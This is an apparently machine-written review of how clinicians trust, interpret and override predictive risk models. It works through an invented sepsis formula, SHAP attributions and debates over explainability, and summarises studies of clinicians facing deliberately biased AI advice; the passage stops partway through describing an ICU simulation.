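# Clinician trust in predictive models for patient care: explanations, adjustment and safe use

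## What it means to trust, explain and adjust a clinical prediction model

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability of a diagnosis or outcome. Hospitals run these models on electronic records to find patients who may develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), get suddenly worse on an ordinary ward, or die. Some are short equations that a doctor could calculate by hand, while others are machine-learning programs with thousands of internal numbers, too many for a person to follow. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction*, distinguish risk prediction from diagnosis. A diagnostic tool usually detects a disease that is already present, while a risk model predicts a future event, so clinicians can't check the prediction when it is made.

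A nurse or doctor has to decide how much weight to give a model's prediction, often within minutes. Researchers, regulators and clinicians have proposed two features that might make that decision safer. One is an explanation, which is information shown with a prediction and meant to show why the model made it. The other is some ability to adjust the model or its input data. "Trust", "explain" and "adjust" each have several meanings.

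### From a patient's data to an alert

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a small model. The one below is invented and unsuitable for clinical use. Its inputs are heart rate in beats per minute, blood lactate in millimoles per litre (lactate tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen) and age in years.

log-odds = −4 + 0.03 × (heart rate − 70) + 0.5 × lactate + 0.04 × (age − 50)

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. On the log-odds scale, each input can add or subtract its own amount while the final risk stays between 0 and 1. The risk is then 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

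For a patient aged 70 with a heart rate of 110 and a lactate of 3, age adds 0.8, heart rate 1.2 and lactate 1.5. Adding these to the intercept of −4 gives −0.5, so the predicted risk is 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or about 38%.

Suppose the hospital has set an alert threshold of 25%. Because the predicted risk of 38% is above the threshold, the software shows a prompt on the nurse's screen. Somebody chose this threshold separately from the formula, and the choice involves a judgment about harm. Of four patients who each have a risk of exactly 25%, one will on average have the event and three will not. Prompting at 25% makes sense only if missing one real case is at least as bad as sending three needless alerts. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms.

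Whether the 38% deserves attention depends on two properties of the model. The first is discrimination, or how well the model ranks patients who go on to have the event above those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC). *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer clinicians, explains that it runs from 0.5 (no ability to tell patients apart) to 1 (perfect separation). An AUC of 0.8 means that if we pick at random one patient who had the event and one who did not, the first will have the higher predicted risk 80% of the time.

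A prediction model is well calibrated if the risks it predicts match how often the event occurs. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* gives the example of a model that assigns a 30% risk to a group of patients, 30% of whom have the event.

A model can have good discrimination and poor calibration, or the reverse. If every risk from the invented formula were halved, the ranking of patients would stay the same, and so would the AUC. But the predicted risk for the patient above would drop from 38% to 19%, which would not trigger the alert. The article *Calibration* says that people often overlook calibration, and *Beyond AUC* advises against clinical use of a model that has a high AUC, poor calibration and no net benefit over existing practice.

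### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

The standard account of trust in machines comes from research on autopilots, ships and factories. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is what the person then does. Trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it, because the person must also form an intention to use the system and be able to act on it. An operator may trust a system and mean to use it, yet have no time to switch it on. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, draws on the same source but links trust and reliance more directly, with high trust leading to reliance and a lack of trust leading to rejection.

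Relying more on a model's advice is good only if the advice is good. The usual way to show this is a two-by-two table.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Clinicians who follow every alert never under-rely on the model, but they over-rely on it whenever an alert is wrong. A study that reports only how often clinicians agreed with a model has therefore not measured appropriate reliance.

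The table, though, leaves out what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. A doctor who had already reached the right answer before the model agreed is still counted in the top left cell, even though the model changed nothing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which asked people to decide once alone and again after seeing the advice. With both answers, researchers can look only at the cases where the advice could have made a difference. They count how often people switched when they were wrong at first and the advice was right, and how often they kept their answer when they were right and the advice was wrong. Real wards seldom record a clinician's first guess before an alert, so these counts are hard to obtain outside an experiment.

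It is also hard to call a probability "right" or "wrong" because, as *Developing clinical prediction models* notes, the model may give a probability while the outcome is simply event or no event. If the invented patient with a 38% risk never develops sepsis, that does not prove the model wrong, because in a well-calibrated model 62 of every 100 such patients will not develop it. Experimenters mostly avoid this problem by using cases with a settled answer. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) instead judges whether the advice was better than, similar to or worse than the answer the person would have reached alone. That standard suits medicine fairly well, since even a mediocre model can give a better answer than a tired doctor, but it again requires knowing what the doctor would have done.

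### Measuring how far advice moves a decision

When the decision is a number, such as a dose or a percentage, researchers can measure reliance by degree. The usual measure, called weight of advice, is

(final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Say a doctor plans to give 100 millilitres of fluid an hour, a model suggests 200, and the doctor settles on 140. The weight is (140 − 100) / (200 − 100), or 0.4, which means the doctor moved 40% of the way to the suggestion. A value of 0 means the doctor did not move, and 1 means the doctor adopted the suggestion in full. A negative value means the doctor moved away from the suggestion. If the first plan and the suggestion are the same, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

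Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite an average weight of about 0.3 for people taking advice in general, and about 0.54 for general practitioners who saw an AI estimate of cancer risk. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, clinicians estimated whether patients with advanced cancer would soon die, and gave a weight of 0.44 to an algorithm's advice and 0.31 to another clinician's. A weight near 0.5 can be sensible, since it amounts to averaging two independent opinions. But the weight doesn't reflect the quality of the advice, so if 200 millilitres had been a dangerous rate, the same weight of 0.4 would have meant moving towards a harmful decision.

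An average can also hide what individual doctors do. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), 32 physicians in Vienna rated the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients before and after seeing a computed probability. The median weight they gave that probability was 0.33. But they did not change their estimate at all in 30% of cases, and the median weight in the rest was 0.5, so it seems hardly anyone consistently gave the advice a weight of a third.

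In the same experiment, physicians reported more trust in the advice when it came with explanations, but there was no clear difference in how much they relied on it. They believed that they were using two systems, only one of which gave explanations, although both gave the same probabilities. When the researchers later asked them to recall how much they had trusted each system, the median was 7 out of 10 with explanations and 4 without. The weight of advice was 0.31 with explanations and 0.35 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trust scores should be treated with some caution because they were collected at least seven months after the last session and only from physicians who remembered. Trust was still related to behaviour, as physicians who reported more overall trust at the end of their session tended to move further towards the advice (a correlation of 0.56).

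In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied 86 intensive care doctors who chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Here too, doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict how closely they followed the AI advice that came with them. A questionnaire about trust or usefulness is therefore weak evidence of what clinicians will do with a prediction.

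### What trust can rest on

If trust is only worth having when it fits the system, its source matters. Lee and See describe three grounds for trust, each with a fairly direct meaning in a hospital.

Purpose covers why the designers built the system and whether people are using it for that. A doctor has little reason for confidence in a model built to predict death in intensive care if it is used for patients on a maternity ward, even if its code is good.

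Process is how the system works and whether its method suits the situation. If a doctor can see that the invented formula relies on lactate, and knows that lactate also rises after a seizure, the doctor has a reason to discount the alert for a patient who has just had one.

Performance is how well the system has worked so far. For a prediction model, this means its discrimination and calibration, preferably measured in the same hospital and in patients like the one being treated.

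Trust that rests on several grounds tends to be stronger than trust that rests on one. Lee and See add that people infer one ground from another, such as a sound method from a good record. They call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the system can do, which is different from the calibration of the risks it predicts.

Research on clinicians uses similar categories. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) starts from earlier evidence that trust depends on how understandable and accurate a model seems, which is close to process and performance. Purpose gets less attention there, but *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* includes it, recommending that a clinical display make clear which patients a model is intended for, along with the risk score, its confidence interval and the source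 of the data.

### Kinds of explanation

Most explanations describe how a model was developed or how it reached a prediction. Mesinovic and colleagues use "interpretability" for the narrower task of relating a prediction to the inputs, and "transparency" for openness about the whole system, including who designed it and how they tested it. The explanations clinicians see on screen are usually of the narrower kind and take a few forms.

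- A feature attribution gives each input a share of the prediction, which for the invented patient could be 1.5 for lactate, 1.2 for heart rate and 0.8 for age (SHAP, the commonest method, produces such shares even for models that are not simple sums).
- A counterfactual explanation gives changed inputs that would have changed the prediction: with a lactate of 1.8 instead of 3, the same patient would have come out just under 25% and set off no alert.
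- An example-based explanation shows earlier patients who resemble this one, together with what happened to them.
- A rule-based explanation gives a condition that the patient meets, such as a lactate above 2 with a heart rate above 100.
- A global explanation describes the model across all patients, for instance by ranking its inputs, and *EXMOS* (2024) adds a "data-centric" kind that describes the data behind the model.

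For a formula as short as the invented one, the formula itself would do as an explanation.

These explanations all describe the model, not the patient's body. A heart rate of 90 would also have brought the predicted risk just under 25%, but a drug that slows the heart could achieve that without treating the infection. A clear explanation also does not guarantee a better decision, since there is little experimental evidence that explanations reliably stop clinicians from accepting bad advice.

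### Five things people call adjusting

A clinician who disagrees with the 38% can respond in several ways, some of which have much wider effects than others.

The simplest adjustment is to override the output, which means acting against it without changing the model or its data. For example, a nurse reads a sepsis alert, examines the patient and decides that no sepsis treatment is needed. This affects one patient, and the nurse can reverse the decision at any time, but a mistaken override can delay treatment by hours. Overrides are hard to count from computer logs. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that users of most systems respond to only 6–45% of alerts, but a clinician may have considered and rejected an unanswered alert, or nobody may have read it.

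Correcting a wrong value in the record is an input edit, a change to one patient's data that changes that patient's prediction. Suppose the laboratory measured a lactate of 1.3 and someone typed 3. With the right value, the log-odds fall to −1.35 and the risk to about 21%, and the alert correctly clears. An input edit has wider effects than an override, because every colleague who opens the chart will see the new value, other models may use it, and it may later end up in training data. Staff can undo the edit if the system keeps the old value and records who changed it and when, but they cannot undo a treatment that someone gave or withheld in the meantime. The software would also clear the alert if 3 were the correct value and someone changed it to 1.3. Input edits therefore raise the question of data integrity, which is whether medical data are accurate and complete, and whether only authorised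 people change them, in a way that others can trace.

Trying values on a scratch copy uses the same arithmetic without that danger. The doctor can enter a lactate of 1.3, see what the risk would be and close the window. As long as nothing is saved to the chart, there is no data to restore, and the result affects the patient only through what the doctor decides next. *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, a pilot study of antidepressant choice, describes a similar approach. Physicians set how much the predicted benefits and side effects should count for a given patient, which could change the ranking of treatments but not the predictions.

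A change to the alert threshold applies to every patient the system monitors. If the hospital raises it from 25% to 40%, the hypothetical patient still has a risk of 38% but no longer triggers an alert, and neither does anyone else whose risk falls between the two thresholds. The change doesn't affect the model's discrimination or calibration. An administrator can restore the old threshold in seconds, but this doesn't recover the alerts missed while the higher one was in place.

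Model steering is the most far-reaching kind of adjustment. People alter the model's training data, variables or settings, which changes its behaviour for all patients. *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (2024) describes three studies in which a total of 174 healthcare experts used explanations of a diabetes prediction model to decide how to change its training data. In the invented formula, suppose that retraining on altered data cut the weight on lactate from 0.5 to 0.3 and left the other numbers unchanged. The same patient, with the same correct blood test, would then get log-odds of −1.1 and a risk just under 25%. So would every later patient with those values, including patients of doctors who had no part in the change and may not know of it. A hospital can reverse the change only if it has kept the earlier model, or the data and settings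 needed to rebuild it, and even then somebody has to notice that the new version is worse.

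## The arguments for and against explanations and clinician control

Most people who want hospitals to show explanations want to use them to catch errors. The clinician sees the reason for a prediction, compares it with medical knowledge, and rejects advice that rests on a bad reason. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of AI explanations with cardiovascular professionals, states that professionals "must be able to understand and verify the logic" of a prediction. This case for explanations could fairly be called "the debugging argument", because programmers look for faults in software in much the same way.

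The argument works well for some mistakes. Suppose again that the laboratory measured a lactate of 1.3 and someone typed 3. A risk of 38% alone gives the doctor no hint of the error. If the screen also lists lactate as the main reason for the estimate, the doctor may check the laboratory report and find the mistake within a minute.

### What the debugging argument assumes

The argument has four steps, and each could fail.

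1. The screen shows the reason that actually produced the prediction. An explanation that merely sounds right would send the doctor to check the wrong thing.
2. The clinician can tell a good reason from a bad one. That takes inputs with a clear medical meaning and some knowledge of how they relate to the outcome.
3. A bad reason makes a wrong prediction more likely.
4. The clinician acts on the difference. This takes time, and it means keeping good advice when its reasons look odd and doubting bad advice when its reasons look fine.

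A model's prediction can be correct even when the reason behind it looks wrong. A well-known pneumonia model gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients because hospitals were treating them aggressively in intensive care, which lowered their risk. Blackman and Veerapen's (2025) review of 34 papers, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, quotes both sides of the dispute over this case. Some writers call the low risk an error of the kind that explanations can expose. Others reply that it was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that the error would be using it to decide who can do without that care. So a doctor can't judge the model's reason without knowing how the hospital intends to use the prediction.

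Explanations have revealed, mostly to researchers, that some real models relied on bad reasons for their predictions. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of death in intensive care for which a priest's visit was a strong predictor that the patient would soon die. Its predictions could go wrong if visiting habits changed. The paper also describes models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays partly from the letter "R" that marks the right side of the image. Spotting bad reasons is harder for a doctor with one patient and one list of reasons than for researchers who can study a model at length. The next section covers Jabbour's experiment, which tested whether clinicians can do it.

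### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Feature attributions are a common way to display the reasons for a prediction, and the invented model is small enough to calculate them by hand. An attribution always compares the patient with a baseline, which here is an average patient with a heart rate of 80, a lactate of 1 and an age of 60. The formula gives this average patient log-odds of −2.8, or a risk of about 6%. The patient who set off the alert has log-odds of −0.5, or a risk of 38%. The attribution divides the difference of 2.3 in log-odds among the three inputs.

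*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. For a linear model whose inputs are assumed to vary independently, each input's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average.

| Input | This patient | Average patient | Weight | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 110 | 80 | 0.03 | 0.9 |
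| Lactate | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Age | 70 | 60 | 0.04 | 0.4 |

The contributions add up to exactly 2.3. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They showed that only one way of dividing a prediction among the inputs has this property and meets two other conditions: a missing input gets no share, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input matters more.

In most machine-learning models, an input's contribution depends on the values of the other inputs. This is also true of the invented model if we measure contributions in percentage points of risk. Changing only the average patient's lactate to 3 raises the risk by about 8.5 points, but making the same change after changing the heart rate and age raises it by about 19.5 points. SHAP averages each input's contribution over every possible order of changing the inputs, which gives 13.9 points for lactate,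 12.5 for heart rate and 5.6 for age, a total of 32.

The choice of comparison matters a good deal. The shares in the previous section, 1.5 for lactate, 1.2 for heart rate and 0.8 for age, were measured from the formula's own zero points (a lactate of 0, a heart rate of 70 and an age of 50). If the hospital instead compares the patient with an average intensive care patient, who has a lactate of 2.5, a heart rate of 100 and an age of 60, the shares become 0.25 for lactate, 0.3 for heart rate and 0.4 for age. Age now has the largest share and lactate the smallest, although neither the patient nor the model has changed.

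### An attribution is not a cause

If someone edits the patient's recorded lactate from 3 to 1 and changes nothing else, the log-odds fall to −1.5, the predicted risk falls to about 18%, and the alert stops. But the edit does not change the patient, so if the blood lactate really was 3, it still is, and whatever raised it is still there.

The edit shows what risk the formula gives for these three values, but the doctor wants to know what would happen to this patient if treatment brought the lactate down. In a real model, the weight on lactate would come from comparing different patients. Those who arrive with a lactate of 3 differ from those who arrive with a lactate of 1 in many other ways, such as how far an infection has spread. The 18% is therefore an estimate for people who arrive with a lactate of 1, and we can learn very little from it about someone whose lactate has dropped from 3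 to 1 after a litre of fluid. The formula has no term for fluid, which might help this patient, do nothing, or overload a weak heart.

To estimate a treatment effect, researchers need a trial or an analysis designed to separate causes from associations. Even defenders of explanations accept this. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, write that an explanation can be read causally only if the model itself is causal. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, say that the patterns attributions highlight may happen to be causal, but that nobody should expect them to be.

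In the invented model, an attribution at least predicts how the model responds to an edit. Lactate's share was 1.0, and setting lactate to its average lowered the log-odds by 1.0. This can fail in more complex models. For example, a sepsis model might predict higher risk at both very low and very high body temperatures. A patient at 35 °C would then get a positive share for temperature, even though a slightly higher temperature would lower the predicted risk.

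Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. For moderately rich models, including ordinary neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at showing whether the prediction would rise or fall with an input. Linear models are an exception, so the invented model is a best case. The theorem concerns what the methods can guarantee. A particular hospital's attributions may still be informative, but the researchers also found failures on eight standard datasets. They recommend running the model many times with different inputs and looking at the results. A doctor who tries values on a scratch copy is doing this by hand, and for questions about the model's behaviour it is more reliable than reading a SHAP chart.

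### Objections to explanations made after the fact

SHAP is a post-hoc method, which means it explains an existing model that may be too complex to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that always matched the model would be a copy of it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

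An explanation can match a model's predictions and still misrepresent how the model makes them. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a second model could use race to imitate the first model's predictions, which would wrongly suggest that the first model used race. SHAP avoids part of this criticism, since the shares it assigns to the inputs always add up to the prediction. But Bilodeau and colleagues show that two models can have identical shares for a patient and still respond quite differently when an input changes.

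*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) replies that we rely on human experts even though they also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgment, and that science uses idealised models which are literally false but still aid understanding. It also cites an experiment in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with heat maps than with the model's output alone. This is a good reply to the claim that inexact explanations are worthless. It gives less support to the debugging argument, because a doctor who rejects a prediction for its bad reason needs that reason to be the one the model used.

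Different explanation methods also often give different reasons for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such conflicts. Explanations counted as conflicting if the methods picked different top inputs, ranked them differently, or disagreed on whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. In a follow-up study with 24 data scientists, 86% of responses showed people either using arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or not knowing how to resolve the conflict.

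Brankovic and colleagues looked for the same problem in records from two Australian hospitals. For predictions of deterioration within eight hours on adult wards, the explanations agreed on the top factor in 84% of cases, on the top two in 20%, and on the top three in under 3%. For predictions of children's readmission within 30 days, they agreed on the top factor in 55% of cases and on the top two in less than 1%. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because the comparison covered a neural network and a tree-based model, which may have used different inputs. Vital signs also change together, so two lists can describe the same illness in different terms. Even so, a list of three reasons looks much more certain than these figures justify.

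SHAP explanations also sometimes gave nurses little they could act on. In 37% of the deteriorations that the tree-based model predicted correctly, the main reason SHAP gave for the prediction was an administrative fact such as length of stay.

One proposed fix is to train models so that different explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers set how much the methods disagree. That would spare clinicians some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

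*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) makes the best-known medical case against explanations. As Cinà and colleagues summarise it, explanations can be useful for studying a model in general but not for deciding about an individual patient. Users often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. If a heat map highlights the area around a kidney, the doctor sees a kidney, but nobody knows whether its shape or a speck nearby drove the prediction. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that heat maps were also consistently worse than radiologists at locating abnormalities on X-rays.

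Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mostly to images. A single pixel has no medical meaning, but a record entry such as blood glucose does, so a clinician can judge whether it should affect the prediction. This seems right for the models in this report, which mainly use records. It supports the assumption that clinicians can understand the reasons given for a prediction, but leaves open whether those reasons accurately reflect how the model produced it.

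### Is accuracy enough?

The philosopher Alex John London questioned in 2019 whether medicine needs such explanations. Blackman and Veerapen describe him as a figurehead of the camp that puts accuracy first. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing why it steadies mood, and other useful drugs have been prescribed with as little understanding. Evidence that these drugs worked justified their use. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. On this view, a hospital that picks a less accurate model because it is easier to understand will miss diagnoses it could have made.

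Critics say that the comparison with drugs is too generous to models. A drug that works in a trial will usually work elsewhere, but a model that works in one hospital can fail in another in the same city. A paper that Blackman and Veerapen quote describes a model for diabetic eye disease that beat specialists during training, then could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. And a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which facts about the patient went into the decision, while a doctor who follows a model's prediction may not.

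Blackman and Veerapen side with London on this point. A doctor can compare a patient with the people in the training data without seeing any reasons for the prediction, just as doctors compare patients with the participants in a drug trial. An explanation also doesn't make a model work in a new hospital. Cinà and colleagues think a hospital doesn't have to choose between thorough testing and an explanation, since it can demand both. They add that trials are slow and costly, so it helps if developers can discard a medically implausible model before a trial begins.

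Much of this dispute depends on what an explanation is for. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity is a problem to the extent that it stops a model from working in new settings or stops clinicians from making good decisions with it. Local testing addresses the first problem more directly than a SHAP chart does. For the second, it matters whether clinicians can identify the patients for whom a generally accurate model is wrong, and they can't do this from an average accuracy figure.

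### Models that people can read

Rudin agrees that clinicians should see a model's reasoning but opposes adding an explanation after the model is built. She argues that developers should instead build models that are interpretable by design, such as a short list of rules or a points score. The model is then its own explanation, so the explanation can't misrepresent how the model works. The invented formula is a model of this type.

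Rudin rejects the usual objection to simple models, calling it a myth that they must predict less well, at least for structured data with meaningful variables, such as most hospital records. The main example is a model with three rules, based on age, sex and past offences. In data from one Florida county, it predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use and that needs more than 130 factors. In medicine, Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke model that was as accurate as the best machine-learning methods and as easy to read as the scores doctors already use.

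Models with fewer inputs also give fewer chances for data-entry errors. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best model overall must be at least as accurate as the best explainable one. That is true, but the two may be equally accurate, and a hospital can choose only among models that have been built. Rudin argues that people who can understand a model find faults in its data and improve it. She recalls a project on New York's power grid where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while these improvements helped far more.

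Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take much more expert work and computing, and that companies may earn less from a formula anyone can copy. Rudin therefore suggests a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. This looks like a sensible default for a risk score built on a few dozen entries in a record. It is less helpful for X-rays, where it is hard even to say what an interpretable model would be. An interpretable model can also mislead someone who assumes its weights represent causal effects, as the lactate edit shows.

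### Accountability and consent

Some arguments for explanations don't depend on whether explanations catch errors. Doctors are responsible for their decisions, and Abgrall and colleagues ask how anyone can take responsibility for advice from a model they do not fully understand. The problem is most serious when doctor and model disagree. One author in the review by Blackman and Veerapen says that a physician whose diagnosis conflicts with that of a black-box model may have no rational way to resolve the conflict.

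A doctor using an unexplained model can still ask how often it is right for similar patients and look for facts that it lacks. Blackman and Veerapen compare such models to clinical guidelines to argue that a doctor can use unexplained advice and still be diligent. They also criticize many writers for treating an unexplained model as if it made the decision alone.

One argument for explanations is that patients cannot freely consent to a treatment if nobody can tell them why a model favoured it. Bjerring and Busch add to this concern in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, arguing that if AI systems come to surpass doctors, doctors will have a prima facie duty to align their verdicts with those of the systems, even though the systems will often be black boxes. Opponents answer that consent has always required an account of risks and benefits, but never of mechanisms.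 Patients already consent to treatment for conditions whose cause is unknown, and for conditions that doctors diagnosed by ruling out the alternatives.

The opponents seem to have the stronger argument about feature attributions. Patients have a good claim to know that a model played a part, how accurate it is, and what the alternatives are, but "lactate contributed 1.0" seems to add nothing to that. Patients have a stronger claim to reasons when a hospital rations something scarce, such as an intensive care bed, because a patient who is denied it needs reasons to contest in an appeal. A clinician can give those reasons, though they will be incomplete if the model's score determined the decision. A later section covers what the law requires.

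Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI must be explainable, and found no consensus and no trend over time.

### The case for letting clinicians overrule a model

Clinicians know things that are missing from the data. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic illustration in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone would then disregard the prediction. Similarly, a doctor may discount a high lactate because the patient has just had a seizure.

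A doctor who adjusts a model's estimate needs to know which information the model already uses. Rudin makes this point about judges, who must combine the seriousness of the current crime with a COMPAS score that leaves it out. Many judges may not know that the score leaves it out. In a hospital, a doctor worried by a patient's fast breathing might raise the model's risk estimate, and would count the breathing twice if the model already used breathing rate. A list of the model's inputs prevents most of this double counting, without any explanation of the individual prediction.

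### The case against

Meehl's book is better known for its evidence on the other side. In all but one of roughly 20 studies, a statistical rule predicted about as well as clinicians or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The rule was clearly better in 33–47% of them, depending on the method of analysis, and the clinicians in only 6–16%. Most of the rest were close to a tie. A rule always gives the same answer for the same data, while people vary from day to day and can give too much weight to a vivid detail.

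Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse against the rule when they also had an interview to go on, which weakens the objection that clinicians at the bedside have more information than the rule. People who combined the rule with their own judgment did not necessarily do better than the rule alone. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a study of progressive brain disease in which a rule classified 83% of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians classified 58% correctly on their own and 75% when they saw the rule's result. They would have been more accurate still if they had followed the rule every time.

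When a model gives yes-or-no advice, overriding it increases the number of right decisions only if more than half of the rejected advice was wrong. This gets harder to achieve as the model improves. Suppose a model is right for 80 patients out of 100, and a doctor overrides it for 15 of them. If the doctor picks those 15 no better than chance, about 12 had good advice and 3 had bad, so the number of right decisions falls from 80 to 71. Some errors also do more harm than others. A doctor who dismisses a true sepsis alert risks a patient's death, which is far worse than the few minutes that might be wasted by examining a patient despite a low score.

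These results don't settle the matter for hospitals. A model that did well where researchers built it may do badly on another ward, and if staff have to follow it, nobody will notice. Broken-leg cases, in which a clinician knows a decisive fact that the model lacks, do occur, even if people think they see them too often. Clinicians may also refuse to use a model that they can't overrule. Researchers studying algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon a model after seeing it make a mistake, have tested whether having some control over a model makes people more willing to use it.

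## Experiments that test whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice

To test the debugging argument fairly, researchers have to mix wrong advice with right advice, hide which is which, and show explanations to only some of the clinicians. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at hospitals in 13 US states. The participants read short case descriptions (vignettes) based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, a condition in which the lungs can't take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide.

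Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician judged how likely each of three diseases was to be the cause: pneumonia, heart failure, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways). According to The Hospitalist, clinicians saw two vignettes without AI, then six with AI predictions, then one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

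Three of the six AI predictions came from a reasonably accurate standard model, and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with heat maps, which colour the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

Without AI, about 73% of the clinicians' judgments were right. The standard model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when shown with heat maps. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding heat maps did not significantly reduce the loss.

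The harm from a bad prediction was therefore much larger than the benefit from a good one. If a model behaved like the standard one for four patients in five and like the biased one for the fifth, the gains and losses would roughly cancel, since 0.8 × 2.9 and 0.2 × 11.3 are both about 2.3 points.

### Why the heat maps didn't help

One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. To build it, the researchers trained a model to estimate age from a chest X-ray and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. In an example published by the University of Michigan, the heat map highlighted the collar bones, the chest bones and the vertebrae. These are a poor place to look for a lung infection, but bones lose density with age, so they are useful for estimating a patient's age. The patient in the example did not have pneumonia, but Michigan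 Engineering reports that some clinicians diagnosed it anyway.

This heat map pointed to the evidence the model really used, so it met the first condition of the debugging argument. The argument must have failed at a later step. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and people are unlikely to look for a fault they have never heard of. In Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour adds that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating before they can use it. That is hard with a heat map of a chest X-ray, because the ribs lie across the lungs in a flat image and a bright patch over a rib could easily be mistaken for one over the lung behind it.

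Jabbour's experiment is strong evidence against relying on heat maps to expose a biased model, but it didn't test a list of reasons drawn from a patient's record, such as "age over 80". Reasons in words would be easier to read, but they might not make bad advice easier to reject. Older people do get pneumonia more often, so a doctor could find the reason sensible and miss that the model was using only age.

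### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Clinicians did much better at catching bad advice in a simulation at Imperial College London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors, one at a time, in a room with a patient mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and, for each, chose the next hour's doses of fluid and of a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure). A screen then showed the doses an AI system supposedly recommended, and the doctor could revise their first choice. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

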